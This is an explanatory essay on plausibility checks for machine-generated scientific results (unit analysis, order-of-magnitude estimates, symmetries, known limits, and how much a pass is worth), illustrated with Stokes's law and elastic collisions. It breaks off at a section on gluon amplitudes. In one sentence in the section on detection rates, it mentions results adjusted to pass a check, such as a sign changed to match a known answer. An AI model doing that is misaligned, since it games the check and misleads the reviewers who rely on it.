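# Plausibility checks on machine results: units, magnitudes, symmetries, limits and conservation laws

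## What a plausibility check is and what a pass is worth

A plausibility check is a quick test of a condition that any correct result must meet, done without redoing the work. Physicists and engineers learn early to check that the two sides of an equation have the same units, that an answer has a sensible size, that a formula reproduces known cases, and that an isolated system ends with as much energy as it had at the start. These tests help people reject wrong results before anyone spends much time on them, but passing them does not prove that a result is right.

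The need for such filters has grown with the supply of results. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with claimed progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer counted fourteen more proofs that needed repairs within the first few days, which they regard as normal at the frontier of mathematics. By OpenAI's own account in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, much less time than a mathematician will need to follow the release's 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem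 line by line.

Other fields face the same problem as mathematics. The preprint server arXiv received 284,486 new submissions in 2025, 53% more than in 2022, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that submissions in the first nine months of 2026 were 30% higher than in the same months of 2025. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that if researchers produce k times as many manuscripts and the pool of reviewers stays the same, the checking time per manuscript falls to roughly 1/k of what it was. In a survey cited by Achim (2026) in *The Verification Bottleneck*, 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The mathematician Terence Tao expects AI-generated proofs to accumulate faster than anyone can verify them. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he sees a place for automatic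 filters because they would save expert attention, but he does not believe that they can replace human referees.

Physicists have reasonably trusted library routines for decades without reading the code, since millions of users would have run into any systematic error. A simulation that an AI wrote this morning has had only one user, which is another reason to check machine output afresh each time. Engelhardt (2026), in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, adds that the simulation's failures look like successes: "A wrong trajectory renders as beautifully as a right one."

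### Three kinds of machine result

Which parts of a result can be checked depends on what the machine has produced. A derivation written by a language model is a chain of steps, in words and symbols, from assumptions to an answer, and a reader can test any line of it. In *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (March 2026), Lu, Jin and colleagues warned that such solutions can be mathematically plausible and still break a conservation law, a symmetry or the agreement of units. Their examples include a model that puts the particles of a system and those of its surroundings on the same sites, although the two are separate by definition. A simulation program written by a language model can be checked in the same way as a derivation, since its steps can also be read.

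A search program fits a formula to data by trying expressions until one matches the measurements. The result has no derivation to check, so we can test only the expression itself and its behavior at values outside the data. The system in *AI Buckingham* (2026) looks for laws this way, and before fitting begins it has a language model compare the units of every measured quantity with documented records.

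A learned simulator is a neural network trained to predict how a physical system behaves without solving its equations. It returns only numbers, such as tomorrow's temperatures over a continent or the positions of a few thousand atoms a moment later, with no steps or formula to check. The checker has to test the output instead, for example by comparing the total energy at two moments, or by rotating the input, running the simulator again and comparing the two results.

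*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that a computer has checked exhaustively down to the rules of logic. Such a proof needs no plausibility check, but someone must still confirm that it proves the intended statement, which is harder than it sounds. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives a short piece of code in the proof language Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because it lets all the numbers be zero. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

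### What the checks test

The dimension of a number is the kind of quantity it measures, written as powers of mass, length, time and so on. A unit is a standard amount of that quantity. Speed has the dimension of length divided by time whether it is in miles per hour or meters per second. If someone calculates the duration of a drive by multiplying the distance by the speed, the result has the dimension of length squared over time instead of time. The formula is therefore wrong for every trip, and we can tell without knowing the distance. A second test checks the order of magnitude, which is the size of a number to the nearest power of ten. In Engelhardt's example, a child adding 53 and 71 should be able to tell that 124 is a reasonable answer and 12.4 is not.

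A symmetry is a change to the inputs that must leave the result unchanged or change it in a known way. For example, rotating a road map by a quarter turn doesn't change the length of the route home, but it turns every arrow along the route by the same amount. A program that found a shorter route on the rotated map would be wrong, whatever the true length is.

A known limit is an extreme or special value of the inputs for which the correct answer is already known. For example, few people can tell by looking whether a formula for the monthly payment on a loan is right, but at zero interest the payment must equal the loan divided by the number of months. For $12,000 over 24 months, that is $500. A formula that gives $520 is wrong, and you can find that out without working through the harder case with interest.

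A conserved quantity is a total, such as energy or mass, that stays constant in a closed system. When ice melts in a sealed jar, for example, the jar's weight stays the same. Most systems of practical interest are open, so a budget replaces the fixed total. The amount of water in a bathtub changes by what the tap adds minus what the drain removes. The budget closes when the change in the amount stored matches inflow minus outflow.

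### What a failure and a pass establish

All of these conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because many wrong results also meet them. For example, calculating travel time as half the distance divided by the speed gives the right dimension but half the correct value. A failed check therefore refutes a result, provided the condition applies to the case at hand, but a pass only raises confidence in it.

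A plausibility check can reject a correct result if the check's assumptions don't hold. A pendulum swinging in air loses energy, and a correct simulation reproduces that loss. A check that the pendulum's energy is conserved would wrongly reject the simulation, because the pendulum by itself is not a closed system. Similarly, theoretical physicists often choose units in which the speed of light equals 1. In those units "energy equals mass" is a correct equation for a body at rest, but a simple unit checker would reject it.

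When a correct result clearly must meet a condition, a reader who knows very little else can reject a result that fails it. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) compared reconstructions of a standard test image for CT, the medical scan that builds a picture from X-rays taken at many angles. Without automatic checks, the AI pipeline assumed that the scan covered 360 degrees when it covered 180. The resulting image broke the rule against negative values 5,326 times. Tissue cannot absorb a negative amount of X-rays, so a reader could reject the image without knowing anything about the angles.

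Yang also describes a hypothetical error that plausibility checks could miss. A program for the thermal stress in a reactor part runs, converges and draws smooth temperature fields, but an unstable time step makes the stresses wrong by a factor of three. The units would be correct, and most rough estimates of magnitude would not catch an error of that size. Engelhardt lists nine types of check, estimates that most take minutes, and writes that they "bound the space of undetected errors; they do not close it."

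How much confidence a pass adds depends on three numbers. Let w be the share of wrong results before the check. Let d be the detection rate, the share of wrong results that the check rejects, and f the false alarm rate, the share of correct results that it rejects. Wrong results that pass then make up w(1 − d) of the whole, and correct results that pass make up (1 − w)(1 − f). The chance that a result is wrong after it has passed is the first amount divided by the sum of the two:

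P(wrong | pass) = w(1 − d) / [w(1 − d) + (1 − w)(1 − f)]

Suppose 40% of 1,000 results are wrong (w = 0.4), and a check rejects half of the wrong results (d = 0.5) and 2% of the correct ones (f = 0.02). It rejects 200 of the 400 wrong results and 12 of the 600 correct ones. That leaves 788 passes, of which 200 are wrong, or about 25%. Among the 212 rejected results, 200 are wrong, or about 94%, and the other 12 are correct results rejected because someone applied the condition badly. A starting share of 0.4 is plausible. When Yang switched off the automatic checks in his company's pipeline, the pipeline failed on 47% of 72 simulation tasks that outside scientists had submitted.

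The share of results that are wrong before the check matters as much as the quality of the check. If nine results in ten are wrong at the outset, as may well happen when a machine attempts hard open problems, 82% of the results that pass the same check are wrong. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) express this as the number of passed candidates an expert must read for each valid one, which is 1.3 when w = 0.4 and 5.6 when w = 0.9. They argue for keeping f very low because, when correct solutions are rare, a filter that discards one may have discarded the discovery.

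Nie and colleagues also measured the two rates for language models that review mathematical proofs. Such a review takes more work than a plausibility check, but the arithmetic is the same. On research-level problems, with false alarms held to 5%, a vote among repeated judgments by one model rejected 36% of the invalid solutions. Having one stage propose specific errors and another test each proposal raised the rate to 58%, and extra training for the testing stage raised it to 62%. At w = 0.4, those rates would leave 31%, 23% and 21% of the passes wrong. The group deliberately used weak models to imitate problems beyond the checker's own ability, so current systems could reach better rates.

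A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one missed. The 788 results that passed the first check include 200 wrong ones. Suppose a second check of the same strength rejects half of these, along with a dozen correct results. Then 100 wrong results remain among 676 passes, about 15%. If the second check catches only errors that the first would also catch, all 200 wrong results remain. They still make up about 25% of the passes, or 26% if the second check also rejects a dozen correct results.

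Checks that test different properties come closer to the good case. A sign error like the one behind the withdrawn manuscripts would pass any unit check, as would a missing factor of two, because neither changes the units. Comparison with a known limit can expose either error. Repeating one check comes closer to the bad case. In the experiments by Nie and colleagues, the detection rate leveled off as they collected more votes from the same model. Engelhardt treats a second answer from the same AI as weak evidence because both answers share systematic biases.

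*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an episode that fits this pattern. OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof in a manuscript by the mathematician Q. Tang, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, also from OpenAI, found no errors. The two-stage checker of Nie and colleagues then found an error that broke the proof. One episode cannot show whether the earlier reviews missed it because of shared blind spots or because the last checker searched harder. Separate tools can also share an error. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a set of checking tools for which a single AI writes all the inputs, and acknowledges that the AI can make the same misreading for every tool.

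The formula also takes d as given, which is unsafe if the result has already been adjusted to pass the check, for example by changing a sign to match a known answer. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) includes this fault in its grading instructions.

Even without that complication, d and f depend on who applies the check as well as on the check itself. Somebody has to pick a limit worth trying and know, for example, that the author set the speed of light to 1. Lu and colleagues found that language models could examine a special case when told to, but were poor at spotting a useful one unprompted. Engelhardt argues that deciding what counts as evidence of correctness is itself the scientific judgment, and that handing it to the system under test is circular. Yang says that software can fully automate the classical mathematical tests of a simulation. The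 disagreement is about who chooses the check and interprets its outcome when plausibility checks work, and how far written rules can replace that person.

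## Checking units and orders of magnitude

The unit check needs little judgment. Once somebody has stated what each symbol means, the rest is arithmetic with small numbers, which a computer can do. Checking an order of magnitude takes more, because the checker has to know roughly how large the answer should be. One formula from fluid mechanics shows what both checks catch and miss. It gives the steady speed at which a small sphere falls through a fluid, and it follows from work that the physicist George Stokes published in 1851:

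v = (2/9)(ρs − ρf) g r² / μ

Here ρs and ρf are the densities of the sphere and the fluid, g is the acceleration due to gravity, r is the sphere's radius, and μ is the viscosity, a measure of how strongly the fluid resists flowing.

### Units as lists of exponents

The first step is to write the dimension of every quantity as a list of exponents. Mechanics needs three, for mass, length and time. Habera and Zilian (2026), in *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs*, use seven, one for each base unit of the International System (SI), because their software also handles electric current, temperature and so on. The check then follows three rules:

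- To multiply two quantities, add their lists. To divide, subtract one list from the other. To raise a quantity to a power, multiply its list by that power.
- Add, subtract, compare or equate two quantities only if their lists are equal. A sum keeps the list of its terms.
- The argument of a logarithm, an exponential or a sine must have a list of zeros, which makes it a pure number.

For exponentials and sines, the third rule follows from the second. The exponential of x equals 1 + x + x²/2 and so on, so if x were a length, the series would add a number to a length and an area.

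For the falling sphere, the lists are:

| Quantity | Mass | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density difference, ρs − ρf | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Acceleration, g | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Radius squared, r² | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Viscosity, μ | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| First three multiplied, then divided by μ | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The bottom row is length divided by time, so the formula gives a speed. If a language model writes r instead of r², the length exponent drops from 1 to 0 and the right side becomes a rate per second, which cannot equal a speed. Switching from meters to centimeters would make the number for the speed on the left 100 times larger but leave the number on the right unchanged, so the equation could hold in at most one set of units.

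If the model's formula has 2/3 instead of 2/9, its units don't change, so it passes the unit check even though every speed it gives is three times too high.

### What units alone determine

The Buckingham Pi theorem shows how far this reasoning can simplify a relation. If a relation involves n quantities with k independent dimensions, we can rewrite it as a relation among n − k dimensionless groups. Each group is a product of powers of the original quantities in which all the units cancel. For the units to cancel, the total exponent must be zero in every dimension. This gives k independent linear equations in the n unknown powers, which leaves n − k independent solutions. Edgar Buckingham published the theorem in the *Physical Review* in 1914, in *On physically similar systems*. *The Pi Theorem Revisited* (Jonsson, 2020) also cites earlier papers by Vaschy (1892) and Federman (1911).

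For a slowly falling sphere, four quantities matter: the speed v, the radius r, the viscosity μ, and the product (ρs − ρf)g, which is the sphere's weight per unit volume after subtracting buoyancy. They contain three independent dimensions, so there is one dimensionless group:

vμ / [(ρs − ρf) g r²]

This group has nothing else to depend on, so it must be a constant. Units alone give Stokes's formula except for the factor 2/9, which has to be calculated from the flow. A unit check will therefore catch any wrong power of r but not a wrong constant. *On Buckingham's Π-Theorem* (2019) describes the theorem as a way to "guess" the structure of a formula.

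The result also depends on having listed the right quantities. A fast sphere must push fluid out of its way, so the fluid's density ρf matters separately from its effect on buoyancy. Including it gives five quantities and two groups. The second group can be the Reynolds number, Re = ρf v D/μ, where D is the sphere's diameter. It compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity. Habera and Zilian work through the closely related case of the drag force F on a sphere, where five quantities also leave two groups: the Reynolds number and the drag coefficient, F/(ρf v² D²). With two groups, the theorem establishes only that one is some function of the other. Finding the function requires an experiment or a solution of the flow equations.

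For a water droplet in air with a radius of 10 micrometers, about the size of a cloud droplet, Stokes's formula gives a fall speed of 1.2 centimeters per second, which is plausible because clouds hang in the air. For a drop with a radius of 1 millimeter, it gives about 120 meters per second, or 270 miles per hour, but a real raindrop of that size falls at 6 to 7 meters per second.

Both calculations have correct units, because a radius is a length whether it is large or small, but the Reynolds number (Re) shows that Stokes's formula is valid only for the droplet. The formula holds when Re is well below 1. Re is about 0.016 for the droplet. For the raindrop it is about 16,000 at the calculated speed, and still nearly 900 at the true speed. A reader who doesn't know how fast rain falls can still find the error by computing Re from the machine's answer, but has to know that the formula has this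 limit.

### Errors that keep the units right

The unit check misses sign errors, as well as wrong constants and wrong regimes. If a program subtracts the densities in the wrong order, it predicts that raindrops rise. The check also misses errors where one quantity replaces another with the same units. Using the diameter instead of the radius, for example, makes the calculated speed four times too high.

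Quantities with different meanings can share a dimension, so a dimension check misses some errors. Torque, the turning effect of a force, and energy are both force times distance, so the check doesn't catch a program that adds one to the other. It also doesn't catch a program that confuses degrees with radians, because both are dimensionless. The sine of 30 degrees is 0.5, but a program that treats the 30 as radians returns −0.99.

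Theorists' choice of units can weaken the dimensional check or remove it altogether. Setting the speed of light to 1 gives length and time the same units, so a formula that is missing a factor of the speed of light passes. Particle physicists usually also set the reduced Planck constant to 1. Every mechanical quantity then has units of some power of energy, and the check still finds some errors. If they also set the gravitational constant to 1, mechanical quantities have no units left, and every formula passes. The check works again only after the constants are put back.

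A check of dimensions can't detect a mix-up between two units of the same kind. NASA lost the $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after ground software reported the impulse from the spacecraft's thrusters in pound-force seconds to a navigation system that expected newton-seconds. Both are units of force multiplied by time. They differ by a factor of about 4.4, so a check to the nearest power of ten could easily have missed the mistake too. Only a check that compares the units each program uses would catch it reliably.

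The unit check and the magnitude check each catch some errors that the other misses. Reference tables list both the viscosity μ and the kinematic viscosity, which is μ divided by the fluid's density. For air, their values in SI units are similar, about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. A program that uses the wrong one gives the cloud droplet a speed of 1.5 centimeters per second instead of 1.2. That number is plausible, but its units are kilograms per square meter per second, so the unit check catches the error. A speed of 120 meters per second passes the unit check, but everyday experience of rain is enough to reject it. Supervising physicists found both unit errors and magnitude errors in AI-written code for galaxy clustering, as a later section describes.

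### Estimating before seeing the answer

An order-of-magnitude check compares the machine's number with one that the checker gets in another way. The second number can be crude. Suppose a program reports 120 meters per second for the raindrop, and the reader has no idea how fast rain falls. At steady speed, the drop's weight balances the force of the air that it pushes aside. That force is roughly the air's density times the speed squared times the drop's cross-section. Setting the two equal gives

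v² ≈ (4/3)(ρs/ρf) g r

which comes to about 3.3 meters per second. The estimate is only half the true speed, but the program's number is more than 30 times larger than the estimate, so the program is almost certainly wrong.

How large a disagreement matters depends on how good the estimate is. Most estimates are products of uncertain factors, so their errors multiply, and it is easier to work with logarithms, where errors add. If someone believes that a value lies between 1 and 100, the middle on a logarithmic scale is 10, not 50. If an estimate is proportional to xᵃyᵇ, and the typical errors in x and y, measured in powers of ten, are s(x) and s(y), then for independent errors the typical error of the estimate is

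s = √[a² s(x)² + b² s(y)²]

Independent errors partly cancel. If four guesses are each good to a factor of 2, their product is typically good to a factor of 4. In the worst case, when all four errors are in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 16.

An input's error matters more when the formula raises that input to a higher power. Suppose we know the cloud droplet's radius to within a factor of 1.5 and the air's viscosity to within a factor of 1.3. Stokes's formula squares the radius, so the radius's error counts double, and the combined error is 0.37 powers of ten, or a factor of 2.3. If a machine reports a speed of 1.2 meters per second for the droplet, we can reject it, because it is two powers of ten above our estimate of 1.2 centimeters per second, more than five times the typical error. But if the machine used 2/3 instead of 2/9 in the formula, its answer would be only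 half a power of ten too high, and we couldn't tell this mistake from an error in the radius.

The checker has to make an estimate before seeing the machine's answer, because people who have seen a number tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10, and 45 in the group that saw 65. Even a number that seemed random changed their estimates, and a machine's answer looks much more relevant than a number from a wheel.

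When an estimate has several inputs, anchoring can bias each of them. Someone who has already seen the machine's answer of 4 centimeters per second for a droplet's speed can choose a radius 1.5 times larger and a viscosity 1.5 times smaller, both reasonable, and raise the estimate from 1.2 to 4. The errors are then no longer independent, because they all shift the estimate toward the machine's answer, and the agreement is very weak evidence that the answer is right. Writing down the estimate and its range before looking at the answer takes little effort and avoids this.

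People also make order-of-magnitude errors, and one in a 2024 study of black plastic kitchen utensils made exposure to a flame retardant seem close to the U.S. reference dose. The study, published in *Chemosphere*, estimated that someone using contaminated utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms of BDE-209 a day. The reference dose is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day, which the study converted to 42,000 nanograms a day for a 60-kilogram adult. But 60 times 7,000 is 420,000. *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* (Liu, Brandsma and Schreder, 2024) acknowledged the error and changed the text to say that the intake was an order of magnitude below the reference dose.

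The units were right, since kilograms cancel and leave nanograms per day. Dividing 42,000 by 7,000 would have exposed the mistake, because it gives a body weight of 6 kilograms, which is that of a baby.

The estimated intake, the other side of the comparison, was also wrong. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025) explained in a second *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* that they had misinterpreted another group's formula for the amount that passes into cooking oil, and that the estimate should have been 7,900 nanograms a day. The ratio of intake to reference dose fell from 83% in the original paper to 8% after the first correction and 2% after the second. Few readers have any intuition for the intake, so finding the second error, a factor of 4.4, required going back to the original formula. Neither error affects the study's main results, the measurements that found flame retardants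 in household items.

### Units in programs and proofs

The unit check is mechanical, so programmers have built it into their tools. Many programming languages give each value a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and reject operations that don't make sense for that type. A unit type extends this to physical quantities. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) describes a small language in which adding meters to feet is an error unless the programmer explicitly requests a conversion. Logarithms and exponentials accept only pure numbers, and a ratio of meters to feet doesn't count as one until the program has converted it.

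Allen cites two findings that suggest how common such errors are in ordinary software. In 2017, Ore and colleagues found inconsistent units in 11% of 213 open-source robotics systems. In 2024, Danish and colleagues reported that a unit checker had found an equation in a widely used weather model that converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, which made the result too small by a factor of a trillion. The presence of this error in working code suggests that people don't reliably notice even enormous errors in quantities they never look at.

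Unit conversion can introduce errors because somebody has to supply the factors. If a programmer declares that a yard is 3 feet, a foot is 0.3048 meters, and a yard is 0.9 meters, the first two declarations make a yard 0.9144 meters, which conflicts with the third. A program could then get different answers depending on which factors it used. Allen's checker finds every such conflict by looking for combinations of declarations whose units cancel. In a consistent set, the corresponding factors must multiply to exactly 1. Here they give 3 × 0.3048/0.9 = 1.016, so the checker rejects the set. It would miss the error if the programmer had declared only that a yard is 0.9 meters, because no other declaration would conflict with it.

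For that case, Allen offers a second procedure, which examines how a program's conversions accumulate. If a program converts meters to feet and back, an error in the factor cancels. If it converts only one way, a wrong factor would change the answer, and the procedure reports the ratio through which this would happen, so a person knows which declarations to look up. The procedure may also not reach a verdict. Allen has proved all the theorems behind these procedures in the proof language Lean.

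Scientific software often has no units to check. Habera and Zilian extended a language for writing the differential equations of physics that treats every expression as dimensionless by default. In their extension, the user supplies a reference quantity with units for each variable, such as 1 volt for an electric potential and 1 meter for a length. The software works through the equation from its smallest parts upward and stops if a sum combines terms with different dimensions. For example, in the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves, one term contains two derivatives with respect to position and another contains the square of a constant κ, so their dimensions match only if κ is one divided by a length. The extension also reports terms that have the same dimension but different scales, which can make the numerical solution unreliable. But the language has no time derivatives, so users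 have to write those themselves and insert the time scale by hand.

Bobbin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover*, put the exponent lists into Lean. They proved that the rules for combining dimensions are consistent and that the Reynolds number is dimensionless. They also defined the Lennard-Jones potential, a standard formula for the energy between two molecules, with its units as part of the definition, so Lean rejects a version that subtracts a length from an energy.

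Even here, the proof is reliable only if the declarations are correct. The code of Bobbin and colleagues includes the constant 683 lumens per watt, which defines the candela, the unit of luminous intensity. A watt is a kilogram meter squared per second cubed, so dividing by it puts the seconds cubed in the numerator. The code puts them in the denominator, both in the declared dimension and in the units attached to the value. Because the two match, a check that compares them misses the error, though a person who knows what a watt is can find it in a minute.

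### Searching only for formulas with valid units

A program that searches for a formula to fit data can use units to exclude bad candidates before trying them, as well as to reject bad answers at the end.

Before its search starts, Udrescu and Tegmark's *AI Feynman* (2019) combines the inputs into dimensionless groups, as in the Pi theorem, so that any formula built from them has valid units. One of its test problems is Newton's law of gravitation with nine inputs: the gravitational constant, two masses, and three coordinates for each body. These contain three independent dimensions, so six dimensionless inputs remain. In the best case, no inputs remain and the program only has to find a constant, as with the slowly falling sphere.

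The review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) reports that AI Feynman recovered all 100 equations in a test set drawn from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while an older program, Eureqa, recovered 71. The use of units doesn't account for all of this difference, because the test compared whole programs, and AI Feynman also trains a neural network to look for symmetries and for ways to split a problem into parts.

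A second approach keeps the original variables and applies the unit rules while the program writes the formula. *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (2023) introduced one such system, PhySO, in which a neural network proposes one symbol at a time. If the formula is for a speed and the network has written (ρs − ρf)gr² and a division sign, the system allows only a factor with the dimension of viscosity to come next. These restrictions greatly shrink the search. In a follow-up, *Physical Symbolic Optimization* (2023), PhySO recovered exact formulas more often than the leading alternatives on problems where all the units were known.

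Fitted constants can weaken a units check. The open-source package PySR, by Miles Cranmer, penalizes formulas with inconsistent units, but by default it lets a fitted constant take whatever units would balance the equation. A formula with r in place of r² can then pass, because the constant can supply the missing unit of length. This flexibility is sometimes right, since real laws contain constants with units, such as Newton's gravitational constant. But the check loses much of its power unless someone who knows the problem specifies which constants the formula may contain. AI Feynman avoids this problem in its tests because a table supplies the units of every variable in all 100 problems.

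### Letting a language model assign the dimensions

All these tools need a person to specify what each symbol means. *AI Buckingham* uses a language model for part of this work. A person describes the problem in words and supplies the data, and the model identifies the quantities and proposes a list of exponents for each. The system then searches 247 records for definitions of similar quantities. It leaves the proposed exponents out of the search so that they can't influence which records it finds. A language model compares the proposal with the records and sends conflicts back for revision. Fixed software then computes the dimensionless groups without using a language model.

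The system's developers, Cheng, Zhang and He, tested this step in 600 trials. Three models each attempted ten physical problems in two wordings, with ten repetitions of each wording. The second wording replaced the name of one quantity with a description. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, did all the checking. A trial succeeded only if the model identified the right quantities and exponents, the check accepted them, and the software could build the groups.

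| Model proposing the dimensions | Success without revision | Success after one revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.5% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 97% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.5% | 98.5% |

The gain was largest for the weakest model and only 2 percentage points for GPT-5 mini. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the records, because the two older models also had a stronger model reviewing their work, and no comparison had GPT-5 mini check without records. Models stronger than any of these are now common and would presumably need revision even less often.

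Students make similar errors. GPT-4o mini gave a temperature difference the dimension of time, perhaps because both often have the symbol T. Two of the models, given the integral of a squared velocity over a distance, left out the extra length that the integration adds, or introduced a mass. In a problem about conducting fluids, GPT-5 mini read η as magnetic diffusivity when it stood for electrical resistivity. The symbol is standard for both, so only the context shows which is meant. The retrieved definitions led to a correction. The problem's original wording states that η is the resistivity.

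The check also produced false alarms. In a problem about rough surfaces, the models assigned every dimension correctly at the first attempt, but six of the 60 trials (10%) failed because of faults in the checker's corrections or citations. This was one of the easier problems, and nearly all its quantities are lengths or pure numbers.

Even when the dimensions are right, the Pi theorem leaves open which dimensionless groups matter and where. AI Buckingham addresses this question. Its developers generated 1,200 data points for friction in a rough pipe, with the friction law changing at a Reynolds number of 3,000. The system split the data near that value. Below the split, friction depended on the Reynolds number, and above it, mostly on the roughness of the wall. A system like this could also detect that raindrops don't follow the law for cloud droplets, if it had data on both.

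It would also need the right list of quantities, which still comes from a person. In the problem with η, the prompt lists six quantities, explains each symbol, and restricts the system to those six. The system can drop an irrelevant quantity, as it did there with the resistivity and the magnetic field, but it cannot add one that the prompt omits. If the list for a falling sphere omits the air's density, the theorem gives a single group with a constant value, and the raindrop's calculated speed is again 120 meters per second.

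## Checking symmetries and known limits

Checking symmetries and known limits can catch wrong constants and reversed signs that unit checks miss, because for certain inputs we already know something about the answer.

Under a symmetry, a change T to the input produces a matching change T′ in the answer, so a correct calculation f must satisfy f(Tx) = T′f(x) for every input x. To test this, we run the calculation on both x and Tx and compare f(Tx) with T′f(x). If the answer shouldn't change, T′ does nothing. To check a known limit, we usually push an input to zero or infinity, or make two inputs equal.

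A symmetry check compares a calculation's results only with each other, so it works even on problems nobody has solved, but it misses any error that respects the symmetry. A limit check compares the results with an independently known answer, but only in the limiting case. For a formula, a few lines of algebra can cover every input at once, whereas a program or learned simulator has to be tested on selected inputs, with an allowance for rounding.

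### A collision between two bodies

Suppose two bodies moving along the same line collide head-on. The collision is elastic, which means that no kinetic energy turns into heat. The masses are m1 and m2, and the velocities before the collision are v1 and v2. The velocity of body 1 afterward is

v1′ = [(m1 − m2)v1 + 2m2v2] / (m1 + m2)

Two symmetries apply. First, it makes no difference which body we call number 1, so swapping the labels must turn this formula into the one for body 2:

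v2′ = [(m2 − m1)v2 + 2m1v1] / (m1 + m2)

If a machine derived the two formulas separately, the swap tests one against the other. Second, an observer on a train moving at a steady velocity sees the same collision with a constant u added to every velocity. Adding u to v1 and v2 must therefore increase v1′ by exactly u. It does, because (m1 − m2) + 2m2 equals m1 + m2, which cancels the denominator.

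Two limits are also easy to check. If the masses are equal, the formula gives v1′ = v2, so the bodies exchange velocities. This is why a cue ball without spin stops when it hits a stationary ball head-on. If the target is at rest and very heavy, v1′ approaches −v1, and body 1 bounces back at its original speed, like a ball off a wall.

If the sign of the second term is flipped, so that the formula has −2m2v2, the units are still right. A target at rest is the natural first case to try, but it misses the error, because v2 is zero and the second term disappears. Equal masses reveal the error: with velocities of 3 and 1 meters per second, body 1 should end at 1, but the formula gives −1. Adding u to both velocities also reveals it, because v1′ changes by u(m1 − 3m2)/(m1 + m2) instead of u.

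Symmetry checks alone can miss errors. Suppose a program returns v1′ = v1 and v2′ = v2, as if the bodies had passed through each other. This can happen in simulations when the time steps are too long, because a fast body can be on one side of the target at one step and on the other side at the next. The result satisfies both symmetries and conserves momentum and kinetic energy, since the velocities haven't changed, so only checking the limits exposes the error.

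### A wrong formula that passes

It is possible to build a wrong formula that passes all of these checks:

v1′ = [m1v1 + m2v2 + e m2(v2 − v1)] / (m1 + m2)

e = 1 − 4m1m2(m1 − m2)² / (m1 + m2)⁴

Here e is the speed at which the bodies separate divided by the speed at which they approached. In an elastic collision e is 1, and the first line then reduces to the correct formula. The second line subtracts an error that is zero in every case we have checked. The factor m1m2 is zero if either mass is zero, and (m1 − m2)² is zero if the masses are equal. Dividing by the fourth power of the total mass makes the error approach zero as one body becomes very heavy, and makes the units cancel. Swapping the labels doesn't change e, and neither does adding a constant velocity. The formula conserves momentum, as it would for any value of e.

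Yet the formula is wrong for most pairs of masses. Suppose a 1-kilogram body moving at 4 meters per second hits a 3-kilogram body at rest. The correct velocities afterward are −2 and 2 meters per second. With these masses e is 0.8125, and the formula gives about −1.44 and 1.81. For an observer moving with the center of mass, the bodies start with 6 joules of kinetic energy and end with 3.96, a loss of 34%.

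| Check | Sign flipped in both formulas | Bodies pass through each other | Wrong e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | pass | pass | pass |
| Label swap | pass | pass | pass |
| Added velocity | fail | pass | pass |
| Equal masses | fail | fail | pass |
| Very heavy target at rest | pass | fail | pass |
| Momentum | fail | pass | pass |
| Kinetic energy | pass | pass | fail |

The flipped sign passes the energy check because it only reverses velocities, and kinetic energy depends on their squares.

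No one would derive the formula with the wrong e by accident, but a neural network trained mainly on equal and very unequal masses could easily make errors of the same shape, small in the cases people check and large in between. A wrong formula can also pass any finite list of limit checks if its error is multiplied by one factor for each limit, chosen to vanish there.

Checking another symmetry, time reversal, would also reveal the error in this formula. If you film an elastic collision and run the film backward, it shows another possible elastic collision. Reversing the final velocities and applying the formula again must therefore give the original velocities, also reversed. In the example, the bodies approach at 4 meters per second and separate at 3.25. After the reversed collision, the formula has them separating at 2.64 meters per second instead of 4.

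We can make a limit a stronger test by also checking how the answer approaches it. Suppose the target is at rest and 100 times heavier than body 1. Body 1 nearly reverses its velocity, so the target gains a momentum of about 2m1v1 and, with it, about 4% of the kinetic energy. Body 1 should then keep about 98% of its speed. The correct formula gives 98%, and the wrong one gives 94%. Physicists supervising an AI-run collider calculation, described in a later section, made a related check by comparing its results with simpler ones that stop at a fixed order of approximation.

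### Checks on a formula for gluons

In February 2026, a group of physicists and OpenAI published a formula about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Few people could judge the formula by looking at it. Physicists use a quantity called a scattering amplitude to calculate how likely particles are to collide and produce a given set of other particles. Each gluon has positive helicity if its spin points along its motion and negative helicity if it points against it. According to textbooks, if only one gluon has negative helicity, the amplitude is zero at "tree level", the first approximation.

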